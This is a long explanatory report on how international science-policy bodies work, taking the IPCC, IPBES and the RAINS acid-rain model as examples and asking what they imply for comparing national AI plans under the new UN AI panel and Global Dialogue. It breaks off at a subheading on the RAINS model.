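# International scientific bodies for comparing national AI plans and planning for shared scenarios

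## What would a scientific forum for national AI plans do?

Many governments now have plans for artificial intelligence (AI), and the plans differ in their aims and in their assumptions about what the technology will do. Researchers and diplomats have asked for some years whether an international scientific body could help. In such a body, experts from many countries would work under agreed rules to give governments common evidence, compare their plans, and take them through the same set of possible futures. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. In August 2025, UN member states took a partial step toward such a body for AI with General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution set up a 40-member Independent International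 Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) and a yearly meeting of governments and others, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue).

In the six months before the Global Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, described them in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computing power, skills and access to AI. Most other groups put safety first.

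This ranking is rougher than it sounds. The questionnaire, reproduced in the submission by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), listed seven themes and let each respondent select up to four. Nobody had to choose between capacity-building and safety, and the order presumably reflects how often each group selected each theme. The safety option read "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which can cover anything from a biased hiring tool to a cyberattack. The respondents were also not a random sample. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, as the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, pointed out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

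Officials may select capacity-building for different reasons. They may believe that severe harms from AI are far off, which is a belief about facts. They may think that shutting a country out of the technology is worse than some added risk of accidents, which is a value judgement. Or they may want computing power that other countries control, which is an interest. The selection alone doesn't show which reason applies, but respondents also had to explain their choice briefly. A forum for national AI plans would start from explanations of that kind.

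### Establishing common evidence

A scientific assessment is a structured review by many experts of what existing research shows, how much confidence each finding deserves, and where experts disagree. A science-policy body is an institution that produces such assessments for governments under agreed rules. It bases its reports on published studies and whatever data companies and governments will share.

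Such a report can settle some disputes about facts. The UN panel's preliminary report found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent (summarised in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Delegates who used to argue about how concentrated AI is can now start from the same figures. They can still disagree about whether the concentration is unfair and who should pay to change it.

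Research on many questions about AI is too thin to support a finding of this sort, but the experts can at least record what nobody knows. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI site, describes agreement on what is unknown as a form of consensus worth having, because without it policymakers hold back for fear of doing too much or too little. At that time, expert estimates of when AI would reach given levels of performance differed by decades, and in some cases by centuries.

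The rule for this work is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". IPCC (2010) states this as its own goal, and the General Assembly gave the UN panel nearly the same instruction. Under this rule, experts may describe what would probably follow from each option but may not choose one. An assessment could report how often outside testing finds dangerous abilities in an AI system and what the testing costs, but it could not tell a government to make testing compulsory. PBMC's *Policy directed by science*, from Brazil's national climate panel, reports that some IPCC authors compare themselves to mapmakers. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs of the UN panel declined to make recommendations in 2026 on the ground that advice would politicise the evidence.

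This distinction is hard to maintain because somebody has to decide which questions the experts will assess, and that decision favours some policies over others. Even if every sentence in its report were accurate, a panel that wrote at length about biological weapons and briefly about access to computing power would have taken a side in the July split.

### Comparing national AI agendas

A national AI agenda is the set of goals, priorities and red lines on AI that a government states in its strategies, laws and diplomatic positions. A comparison would draw on these documents, and much of the material already exists. The OECD's Policy Navigator lists more than 2,200 AI policy initiatives from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations, and governments check the entries.

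Once the forum had collected national plans in a repository, its analysts would have to describe them in common terms, covering what each government counts as an AI system, which uses it treats as high-risk, and which harms it expects and how soon. They would then show where the plans agree, where they conflict, and where officials use different words for the same thing. The OECD told the UN in its submission that inconsistent definitions, risk categories and reporting duties raise costs for developers and complicate the use of AI across borders. Some of these differences probably reflect no disagreement, and officials could remove them fairly easily once somebody had laid them side by side.

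Comparing plans can also identify the assumption behind a dispute. At Geneva, the US delegate spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, while the EU emphasized an independent scientific baseline and the danger of a race to the bottom. Analysts could ask each side what it expects to happen if its rivals regulate less. If the answers differ, part of the dispute is factual, and analysts can refer that part back to the experts.

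Any such exercise can make conflicts of value clear, but it will not resolve them. For example, the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable because of the risk to human rights and democracy. CCIA (2026), a submission from a technology trade association in Washington, instead defined success as a forum in which industry has equal standing with governments.

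Governments' interests are even harder to compare, because governments seldom state their whole agenda and have reasons to keep their real limits vague before a negotiation. Member states also confined the UN panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI, which excludes some of the most serious conflicts between their interests.

### Working through scenarios together

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test their plans. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A forecast is a statement of what is expected to happen, usually with a probability. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from CPUC, California's utilities regulator, describes a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve.

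A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a 60 per cent chance that AI will handle most call-centre work by 2030. In a scenario, participants suppose that this happens and that three foreign companies own the systems, then work out what a country that depends partly on call centres for income would do. They can do this without agreeing on the probability.

Scenario writers begin with critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly and whose course is unknown, and combine several of them. How fast AI improves and how widely computing power spreads would be two candidates. Taking a high and a low value for each gives four futures. The assessed evidence helps to rule out implausible combinations, and the national agendas supply the plans to test. For each future, officials then ask what their own plan would achieve and how they would react to one another. They should finish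 with a list of measures that work in most of the futures and a list of cases where one country's response would hurt its neighbours. IPCC (2007) says that one purpose of its emission scenarios is to inform negotiations over possible agreements.

This exercise has some promise for addressing the July split. A government that puts capacity first could examine what its plan would need if serious misuse came early. Groups that put safety first could examine a future in which strict rules leave poorer countries without useful systems. They might find measures that serve both aims, such as training people in developing countries to test AI systems. The exercise cannot establish which future will arrive or oblige anyone to act on what they learned. It also gives influence to whoever selects the scenarios, because participants will not prepare for futures that are left out.

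### How such a body differs from other institutions

Unlike a regulator, a science-policy body cannot make binding rules or penalise those who break them. Its assessors mostly work from evidence that others have published, whereas an inspectorate sends people to verify whether a state or company is keeping its commitments. The IPCC, as PBMC explains, does no research and takes no measurements, while a joint research laboratory runs its own experiments. At a treaty conference, states bargain over obligations and scientists can at most supply facts.

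*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the separation of these functions to 1955, when the General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The committee evaluates sources and risks of radiation, and other bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to shape standards. Velasco and colleagues believe this separation has helped the committee keep its scientific authority for nearly seventy years. The separation also means that the committee depends on others to act.

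### Three tests: credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Governments may not use a forum's work even if its scientists are good and its review is careful. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied cases ranging from water management in the United States to El Niño forecasting in southern Africa. They concluded that information reaches decisions only if several audiences at once find it credible, relevant and legitimate. Information is credible to an audience that thinks it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time for it. It is legitimate if the audience regards the process that produced it as fair and attentive to the audience's own values and circumstances.

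The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 shows that a report can pass one of these tests and fail others. Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, recount that more than 1,500 scientists took part, that the report ran to over 1,000 pages, and that reviewers generally liked it. Its intended readers, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it, and some developing countries were hostile. The organisers had kept their distance from the convention's politics to protect the science, so they answered questions the delegates had not asked. They also looked high-handed; one critic complained that "the scientific community just decided we needed this and did it". Governments, by contrast, had asked for the IPCC.

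When government officials help frame a panel's questions, the answers are more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Choosing members is also harder in AI because so much of the expertise is in companies. By 2022 more than 70 per cent of AI PhDs were going into industry, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. Without industry scientists, a panel may miss what the newest systems can do, but if most of its members come from industry, many governments will see it as a lobby.

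*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management to argue that the three tests mainly reflect scientists' views. The policymakers cared about applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. The disagreement is limited, because Cash and colleagues already count timing as part of relevance, and urban water management is very different from arm's-length diplomacy between states. But the emphasis on timing suits AI, which can change a good deal between one annual report and the next.

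### The case for a forum, and the case against

The argument for a forum is that governments are making expensive and partly irreversible choices about AI using different and often poor information. Velasco and colleagues argue that without a settled view of what AI is and what it can do, policies are liable to be scrapped and rewritten. Smaller countries often cannot pay for their own analysis, as large ones can, so a common assessment may be the only independent account they get. A forum would also give governments a regular occasion to find out which of their disagreements are misunderstandings, which would be much less damaging than finding out in the middle of a negotiation.

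However, the most important conflicts may be about interests, in which case agreeing on the facts would not resolve them. Velasco and colleagues recount how decades of studies converged on the finding that approved genetically modified crops carry no greater health risk than conventional ones, which the World Health Organization endorsed. The dispute still continued, often over ethics, economics and governance. Similarly, two governments can accept all of the UN panel's figures on AI and still want opposite things if one's companies own most of the computing power and the other's own almost none. Agreement may even make conflict worse, because two rivals who both become convinced that the leader in AI will gain a lasting military or economic advantage have more reason to race than when they were unsure.

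Political and commercial interests can also influence the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC but noted that its reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They expected an AI body to face the same pressure from governments and from frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems).

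The objection is decisive against anyone who expects science to end the rivalry over AI, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that science can narrow the argument. The crop studies did not stop the argument, but they moved much of it from a question that evidence could answer to questions that it could not, which politicians have to decide anyway. Research could do the same for part of the July split, because whether severe harms are likely during a five-year national plan is largely a matter of evidence, however thin the evidence is today.

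The first Global Dialogue did not get that far. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a summary from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), the co-chairs list four areas of emerging convergence, including the need to close divides in computing power and skills and to weigh AI's opportunities against its risks. Every government can agree to both, but that doesn't help a finance ministry with one budget decide which to fund first. If richer countries want safety commitments and poorer ones want computing power, they may be able to trade. Assessments and scenarios could show each side what it would gain, but the governments would still have to negotiate the terms.

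## How does the IPCC produce findings and scenarios that governments accept?

The IPCC's member governments decide what its scientists will assess, comment on their drafts, and agree on the most widely read part of each report line by line. Between these steps, the scientists work on their own. This arrangement explains much of the IPCC's standing with governments and much of the criticism it receives.

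The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC. Its highest authority is the plenary, where all member governments meet and decide by consensus. The plenary elects a group of experts, the Bureau, to run each assessment cycle, which lasts about six years. Three working groups, led by co-chairs from the Bureau, write one volume each. The first covers the physical science, the second covers impacts and adaptation, and the third covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions. Each volume has long chapters, a short summary for policymakers, and usually a technical summary.

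The mitigation volume of the Fifth Assessment Report took six years from the first decision to publication. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings, published the dates and a detailed account of the final session in *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). IPCC (2013) sets out the panel's procedures for preparing reports.

### Setting the questions and choosing the authors

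In April 2008 the plenary met in Budapest and agreed to prepare a fifth assessment for completion in 2014. Participants at a scoping meeting in Venice drafted chapter outlines in July 2009. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate people for scoping meetings, and the working group's Bureau picks the participants, who can include officials as well as scientists. The Venice outlines were only proposals, which the plenary considered in Bali that October. Under the rules, the plenary decides at this stage whether to have a report at all and sets its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

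Governments have their best chance to influence what a report will be about when they negotiate its outline, which contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points. De Pryck, who has observed IPCC plenaries since 2014, describes the bargaining in *Governmental Approval*. Delegates ask for the report to cover questions that matter to their own policies, and they also try to keep subjects out. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel", and some any reference to the national pledges under the Paris climate agreement. Once the outline passes, the authors have considerable freedom under each heading.

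Governments, observer organisations and the working groups' Bureaux then nominate authors. The working group's Bureau selects them, and it may choose people whom no government nominated on the strength of their publications. It must aim for a range of views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. Governments can give general guidance, and the Bureau must explain afterwards how it chose, but the rules give no government a veto over an individual author. More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the Fifth Assessment.

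### Drafting and review

IPCC authors write the first draft from published research. They have to present each competing view that has significant support, along with its arguments. They also describe the uncertainty of their findings in standard terms. Confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high". When the evidence supports a numerical estimate, they can also state likelihood, which ranges from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". These terms let readers compare how firm two findings are, even when different teams wrote them.

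Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments receive this draft for information only. They comment on the second draft, alongside the experts, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot have written or reviewed it, to help the authors deal with the comments. The authors must take account of governments' comments, but the authors decide what to change. After publication, the IPCC releases the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see what each government asked for.

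The co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary for policymakers, which goes through a further round of government comments. By the start of the final session in 2014, the mitigation group had received more than 38,000 comments from experts and governments. According to De Pryck, authors use the comments to predict which sentences will cause trouble. Some then censor themselves, while others keep the sentences and prepare to defend them. Governments may therefore influence a summary before the final session begins.

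### Line-by-line approval

Under the procedures, governments endorse reports in three ways. They *approve* a summary for policymakers, which means discussing and agreeing every line. They *adopt*, section by section, the longer part of the synthesis report, which draws the three volumes together. They *accept* the chapters as a whole, without discussing them line by line. Acceptance means that governments regard the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and after acceptance they make only editorial corrections and changes needed to match the summary.

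An approval session usually lasts a week. The chair opens the draft for discussion one sentence at a time, with the text in track-changes mode. Delegates object that a sentence is unclear, unbalanced, inconsistent with the chapters or too close to a policy recommendation, and the authors answer or offer new wording. If a few delegations remain unsatisfied, they meet the authors informally in a "huddle". If many do, the chair sets up a contact group in a separate room, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when no delegate asks to speak.

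If there is no agreement, the dissenting view can go into a footnote or the minutes, or governments can delete the passage by consensus. They cannot easily change a statement without the authors' consent, which De Pryck notes would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the Fifth Assessment, recalled that they did so when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from its synthesis report, and that the delegates reached agreement the next day.

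The Berlin session shows how line-by-line work can change a sentence. The draft summary attributed 80 per cent of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar and others, wanted the sentence to cover 1970 to 2010 and proposed removing the words "fossil fuels". Its delegate expected the share to be lower over four decades. Germany, the United Kingdom and others wanted to keep the text as it was, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of the panel's responsibility. A smaller group then worked out a replacement. In the final text, fossil fuels and industrial processes account for about 78 per cent of the increase since 1970, and for a similar share since 2000. The new sentence is clumsier, but as a result of the objection it covers a longer period,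 and the finding is about as strong.

Other sentences were weakened. The draft said that emissions had risen faster in the 2000s than in any of the previous three decades. After objections, this became a statement that emissions had continued to increase, with larger absolute increases toward the end of the period. China questioned the confidence that the authors attached to two figures for cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and delegates agreed to drop the figures and keep the general statement.

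### The country groupings of 2014

The hardest dispute in Berlin was over how to group countries. The authors had used the World Bank's four income levels in figures showing each group's emissions and how fast they were growing. They told delegates that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed. They also said that researchers used it widely and that four groups showed the differences best.

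Several developing countries objected that the categories had nothing to do with climate change, that sorting countries by their income at one point in time biased the results, and that income does not reflect a country's history. One of the written comments on the final draft, all published by the IPCC, had already warned that comparisons over time become unreliable because countries move between groups as their incomes change. Opponents also described the issue as highly political. Governments were then negotiating a new climate agreement and would draw on the summary.

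A contact group met over three days. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to use four groups that largely matched the old ones. Several countries rejected this as well, which suggests the label was a small part of the problem. On the Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the group's co-chairs, told the plenary there was no consensus. Delegates agreed to delete every figure in the section that used income groups, and a figure that used regions.

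The deletion affected only the summary for policymakers. RealClimate (2014), a blog written by climate scientists, pointed out that the figures were still in the chapters and the technical summary. One figure showed emissions rising over the previous decade in upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, and stagnating in high-income countries such as Germany. According to the minutes of the session (IPCC, 2014), thirteen countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Maldives, recorded reservations about the groupings when the plenary accepted the report. But they could not remove the material from the chapters. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reported that the journal *Science* published one of the deleted charts in July.

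The objectors had a reasonable point, because putting a country in a group implies which others it should be compared with, and emissions data alone cannot settle that. Edenhofer himself said afterwards that the IPCC's real challenge lay in "the entanglements of facts and values", according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. But the deletion had a drawback for some of the poorest countries. The authors had warned that other groupings would hide the low-income group, whose contribution to emissions was still low.

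An AI panel could expect the same trouble. The UN panel's figures for the American and Chinese shares of computing power compare countries directly, which makes them obviously useful in a negotiation. If governments had had to approve the figures line by line, they might well have removed them, as they did the income groups.

### Does approval dilute the findings or bind governments to them?

The social scientists whose work De Pryck reviews think politics affects the IPCC's summaries, although the IPCC's leaders denied this for many years. Sir John Houghton, a former member of the Bureau, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed the wording for political or ideological reasons. Early studies documented attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to focus discussion on the remaining uncertainties about human influence on the climate. Later studies describe summaries that avoid naming the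 countries or industries responsible, and a process that can end in generalities that nobody opposes. A small group of countries does most of the talking. In 2014 governments also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, had worked, which was also relevant to the negotiations then under way. Some authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers.

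The argument for approval is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed word by word. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had "full ownership" of the Fourth Assessment because they had all approved it. Participants generally expect nobody to reopen an approved finding in the climate treaty talks, and campaigners now cite the summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the text clearer and some provide a needed "reality check" on abstract statements.

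This commitment has limits. Governments approved the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. Approval probably makes it harder for a government to say that the science is wrong, but it does little to make the government act on the science.

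Both readings can be correct because they apply to different kinds of sentence. In Berlin, the statement about fossil fuels was kept despite a determined objection, with its number nearly unchanged, while the figures that sorted countries into groups were removed. Approval seems to work reasonably well for findings about the world as a whole, and badly for findings that indicate who should pay or cut emissions. Some researchers therefore want the chapters and technical summaries to get more attention, since governments are less likely to have toned them down. Others would move the most political questions into separate studies that governments do not control.

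### How the biodiversity body differs

Member states also approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012. Unlike the IPCC, IPBES has no permanent working groups and forms a separate team for each assessment. The IPCC's Bureau leads its scientific work, whereas IPBES has a Bureau for administration and a 25-member Multidisciplinary Expert Panel for the science, with five members from each UN region. The panel selects the authors and can choose no more than a fifth of them from outside governments' nominations.

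IPBES draws on indigenous and local knowledge as well as published research, and its mandate includes capacity-building and policy support. This mandate is somewhat relevant to AI because capacity-building was the governments' top priority before the Geneva meeting, and an IPCC-style panel that only writes reports would provide little of it.

### Building shared scenarios

Projecting the climate of 2100 requires assumptions about emissions, which depend on population, income, technology and policy. If every research team makes its own assumptions, a reader cannot tell whether the results of two studies differ because of how they model the climate or because of what they assume about the economy. Shared scenarios remove that problem by giving all the teams the same assumptions.

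At first, the IPCC produced the scenarios itself. In 1992 it published a set of six, IS92a to IS92f, which ran to 2100 and assumed no new climate policy. They differed in population, economic growth and energy supply. Many researchers used only IS92a, which was near the middle of the set, treating one scenario rather like a forecast.

The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) replaced the IPCC's earlier scenarios in 2000. It started from two uncertainties: whether the world would become more integrated or more regional, and whether people would put economic growth or the environment first. Combining these gave four storylines, A1, A2, B1 and B2. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios with numbers for population, income, energy use and emissions. The report assigned no probabilities and again left out climate policy. Governments approved its summary line by line,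 so they had some ownership of the scenarios as well as the findings.

The SRES method was slow because each group of researchers had to wait for the one before it. Economists projected emissions, climate modellers used those projections to estimate warming, and only then could other researchers study the effects on crops or rivers. Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, also criticised the scenarios for comparing incomes at market exchange rates. They argued that this exaggerated the gap between rich and poor countries, and therefore the growth needed to close it. The SRES team replied that the choice of exchange rate had little effect on projected emissions.

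In 2006 the IPCC decided to leave scenario building to researchers and limit itself to encouraging and assessing their work. But when the plenary ordered the Fifth Assessment in 2008, it still set the delivery dates so that authors could make significant use of the new scenarios. The IPCC also pays for meetings, and its revised 2014 budget included 140,400 Swiss francs for one on scenarios.

#### Concentration pathways and socioeconomic pathways

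The researchers separated the physical part of a scenario from the social part so that different groups could work on them at the same time.

The physical part consists of the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each one specifies emissions and atmospheric concentrations of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, and changes in land use, up to 2100. Its number gives the radiative forcing in that year, which is the extra energy the Earth retains compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. The original four were 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. Modelling groups in the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Austria supplied one each. Different combinations of population, wealth and technology could lead to a forcing of 4.5. The pathway does not specify which one produced the emissions, and climate modellers could start work without knowing.

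The five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how society might develop. Each has a narrative and projections of population, education, urbanisation and economic output. In SSP1 the world turns toward sustainability, and in SSP2 past trends continue. In SSP3 countries become nationalist and compete, in SSP4 inequality deepens within and between countries, and in SSP5 the world economy grows fast on fossil fuels. The designers arranged the pathways by how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. They left out climate policy so that others could add it and measure its effect.

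To combine the parts, a modelling team takes one society, such as SSP2, and calculates its emissions without climate policy. It then adds policy, usually a carbon price, until the forcing in 2100 falls to the chosen level. The result is a scenario such as SSP2-4.5, and the team can report what it cost and which technologies it needed. Repeating this for each society and each level produces a grid, in which empty cells show the combinations that the teams could not produce. In the original set of runs, no team could bring SSP3, the world of rivalry, down to 2.6 with the policies it assumed, and only SSP5 without climate policy reached 8.5.

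If one team studies floods in Bangladesh and another studies wheat in Argentina, and both use the SSP2-4.5 scenario, an IPCC author can put their results side by side because both studies assume the same future. If two flood studies that use the scenario disagree, the cause must lie in their climate or flood models. A government can also test an adaptation plan against both SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0 to find out how much of the plan depends on how the rest of the world behaves.

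#### Who builds the scenarios, and whose futures they leave out

Today a handful of institutes produce most of the scenarios, using integrated assessment models that link the economy, energy, land use and climate in one calculation. They include the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, the Potsdam Institute in Germany, and government or national laboratories in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. ScenarioMIP, a project of the World Climate Research Programme, then selects a few scenarios for the world's climate models to run. For the Seventh Assessment it has defined a new set and dropped the old 8.5 level as no longer plausible, given cheaper renewable energy and the policies countries have adopted. Many studies had treated 8.5 as a forecast by calling it "business as usual", a mistake researchers also made with IS92a.

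Critics object that a few models determine which futures anyone considers. Most of these models calculate the cheapest way for the world as a whole to meet a target, so they tend to place emission cuts where these cost least, often in poorer countries, and leave the question of who should pay to be settled later. All five SSPs assume that average world income keeps growing, so a government cannot use them to examine a long stagnation. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, two scholars of climate politics, have argued that the models also made large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air look like a normal policy option before anyone had shown that it would work at that scale. The models included it because, under their assumptions, it cost less than faster cuts.

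Any group may contribute scenarios, and teams submitted more than 3,000 for the mitigation volume of the Sixth Assessment. This openness does not remove the imbalance, because a group with a large model can submit hundreds of variations, while most countries have no such model. Governments approved the summary of SRES, but as a side effect of the 2006 change, no plenary approves the RCPs or the SSPs. Researchers can now revise scenarios without waiting for diplomats, but governments have less reason to regard the scenarios as their own.

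### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

The plenary's control over schedules used to attract little attention, but it has now held up the Seventh Assessment for almost three years. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree on when the three volumes should appear (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). They had approved the outlines in February 2025, and the authors were already well into drafting.

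Countries disagree over whether all three volumes should come out in time for the second "global stocktake", a formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate conference in late 2028. The stocktake's results are meant to guide the next national targets and decisions on climate finance. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of the countries that want at least one volume to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that were left when the Addis Ababa session ended.

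| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Countries that favour the faster options say that the stocktake needs current science. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) notes that governments may otherwise plan their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far warming can be reversed. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Opponents answer that less than three years is too short for authors who started only after their selection in August 2025, and that developing countries need time to review the drafts. They also say that fitting the reports to the stocktake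 would politicise the science. Both camps say they are defending inclusion, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin observed of an earlier round.

The argument about time has merit, since small delegations struggle with thousands of pages. But the dates also matter politically, because two of the options would delay the volumes on climate impacts and on ways to cut emissions until 2029. Even the fastest schedule would deliver only the physical science volume before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. The remaining dispute is over whether the other volumes will be ready when ministers meet at the end of 2028.

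The deadlock then spread to the budget, because some countries rejected versions that seemed to favour one schedule. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC's secretariat cannot spend the funds it holds, even on authors' meetings. Governments met online in early December and agreed a budget for 2027, but deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting describes the budget as partial and quotes the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, calling it a "severe compromise". A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. More than 30 had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections.

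Skea had said in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. By postponing the decision to March, the plenary has probably given opponents of the faster schedule what they wanted, without any government having to vote for it. Under a consensus rule, a few members can make a report less useful by delaying it, even if they don't change its text.

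Changing the rules is also slow. The IPCC is supposed to review its principles and procedures every five years. The Bureau prepared proposals in 2020, but the plenary due to consider them met online because of the pandemic and postponed the item. In early 2026, the IPCC's executive committee was still discussing how to start the review, according to the record of its meeting (IPCC, 2026).

### A summary that governments did not approve

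UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* covers climate, biodiversity, land and pollution together, and also has a summary that UNEP submits to governments for approval. Governments met in Nairobi in late October 2025 to approve the summary of the seventh edition, GEO-7, but could not agree on a text. Several objected to passages on fossil fuels and plastics. UNEP published the full assessment that December without an approved summary.

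In Berlin in 2014, governments saved the summary by deleting the disputed figures. In Nairobi, the disputed passages concerned the main causes of the problems under assessment, and a summary without them would have been hard to defend. The scientists kept their text but lost the governments' endorsement. An AI body that required line-by-line approval would risk the same outcome whenever its central findings threatened the interests of a few determined members.

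## When has a shared scientific model helped opposed states negotiate?

Researchers use shared climate scenarios mainly to make their studies comparable. In two other cases, diplomats used a scientific model during negotiations to work out what each proposal would cost or earn them. A model here is a set of equations that represents a real process well enough to calculate the results of a choice. In the early 1990s, European governments from both sides of the old Cold War divide used a model to share out cuts in sulphur pollution. In the late 1970s, rich and poor countries used another to agree on what companies should pay for mining the deep seabed.

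### Acid rain and the RAINS model

Power stations that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which can cross several borders before it falls and acidifies lakes and soils. Eleven western European countries began a joint study of this movement in 1972. In 1979, 35 countries, including the United States and Canada, signed a convention on cross-border air pollution, and the UN took over the measurements, as Førsund (1999) recounts in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*. The first sulphur protocol, in 1985, committed every country that joined to a cut of at least 30 per cent. Governments reached that agreement without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

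Requiring every country to cut sulphur emissions by the same percentage is easy to negotiate but wasteful. Some sulphur falls in the sea or on soils that neutralise acid, while some falls on lakes where a small amount kills the fish. The cost of removing a tonne also varies between countries.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in 1972 as a project of scientific cooperation between East and West. Between 1983 and 1988, its researchers built the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, or RAINS. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, describes two ways to use the model. Researchers could enter a pattern of energy use to estimate where sulphur would fall, some of its effects, and the cost of controlling it. They could also enter an environmental target to find the best geographical distribution of emission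 cuts.

#### From energy plans to the cheapest set of cuts

The calculation begins with each country's expected energy use. The version that governments used for their next round of talks was based on national energy projections that covered 22 types of fuel in six economic sectors, according to UNECE (1998), the UN commission that administers the convention. Multiplying the amount of each fuel used in each sector by the sulphur it releases per unit gives the country's future emissions if it takes no further measures.

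The modellers then listed ways to reduce those emissions, such as low-sulphur coal or equipment that removes sulphur from chimney gases. They estimated the cost per tonne of each measure and ranked the measures from cheapest to most expensive to produce a cost curve for every country. Governments supplied some of the information. Førsund notes that little of this information existed before the negotiations, and that governments probably fully know their own costs only because they took part in this work for years.

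To follow the sulphur across borders, the modellers divided Europe into about 700 squares, each 150 kilometres wide. They used weather data and readings from monitoring stations to estimate what share of each country's emissions falls in each square. The deposition in square *j* is then

*dⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ eᵢ + bⱼ*

where *eᵢ* is the emissions of country *i*, *aᵢⱼ* is the share of them that reaches the square, and *bⱼ* is background sulphur from natural processes and other continents. The shares are averages over several years. Variation in the weather makes them uncertain by roughly 9 to 15 per cent.

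The modellers compared the deposition in each square with its critical load, an estimate of the exposure below which, as far as scientists know, sensitive parts of the environment suffer no significant harm. Finally, the computer searched for the set of national emissions that kept every square within a chosen limit at the lowest total cost.

#### Two countries and a lake district

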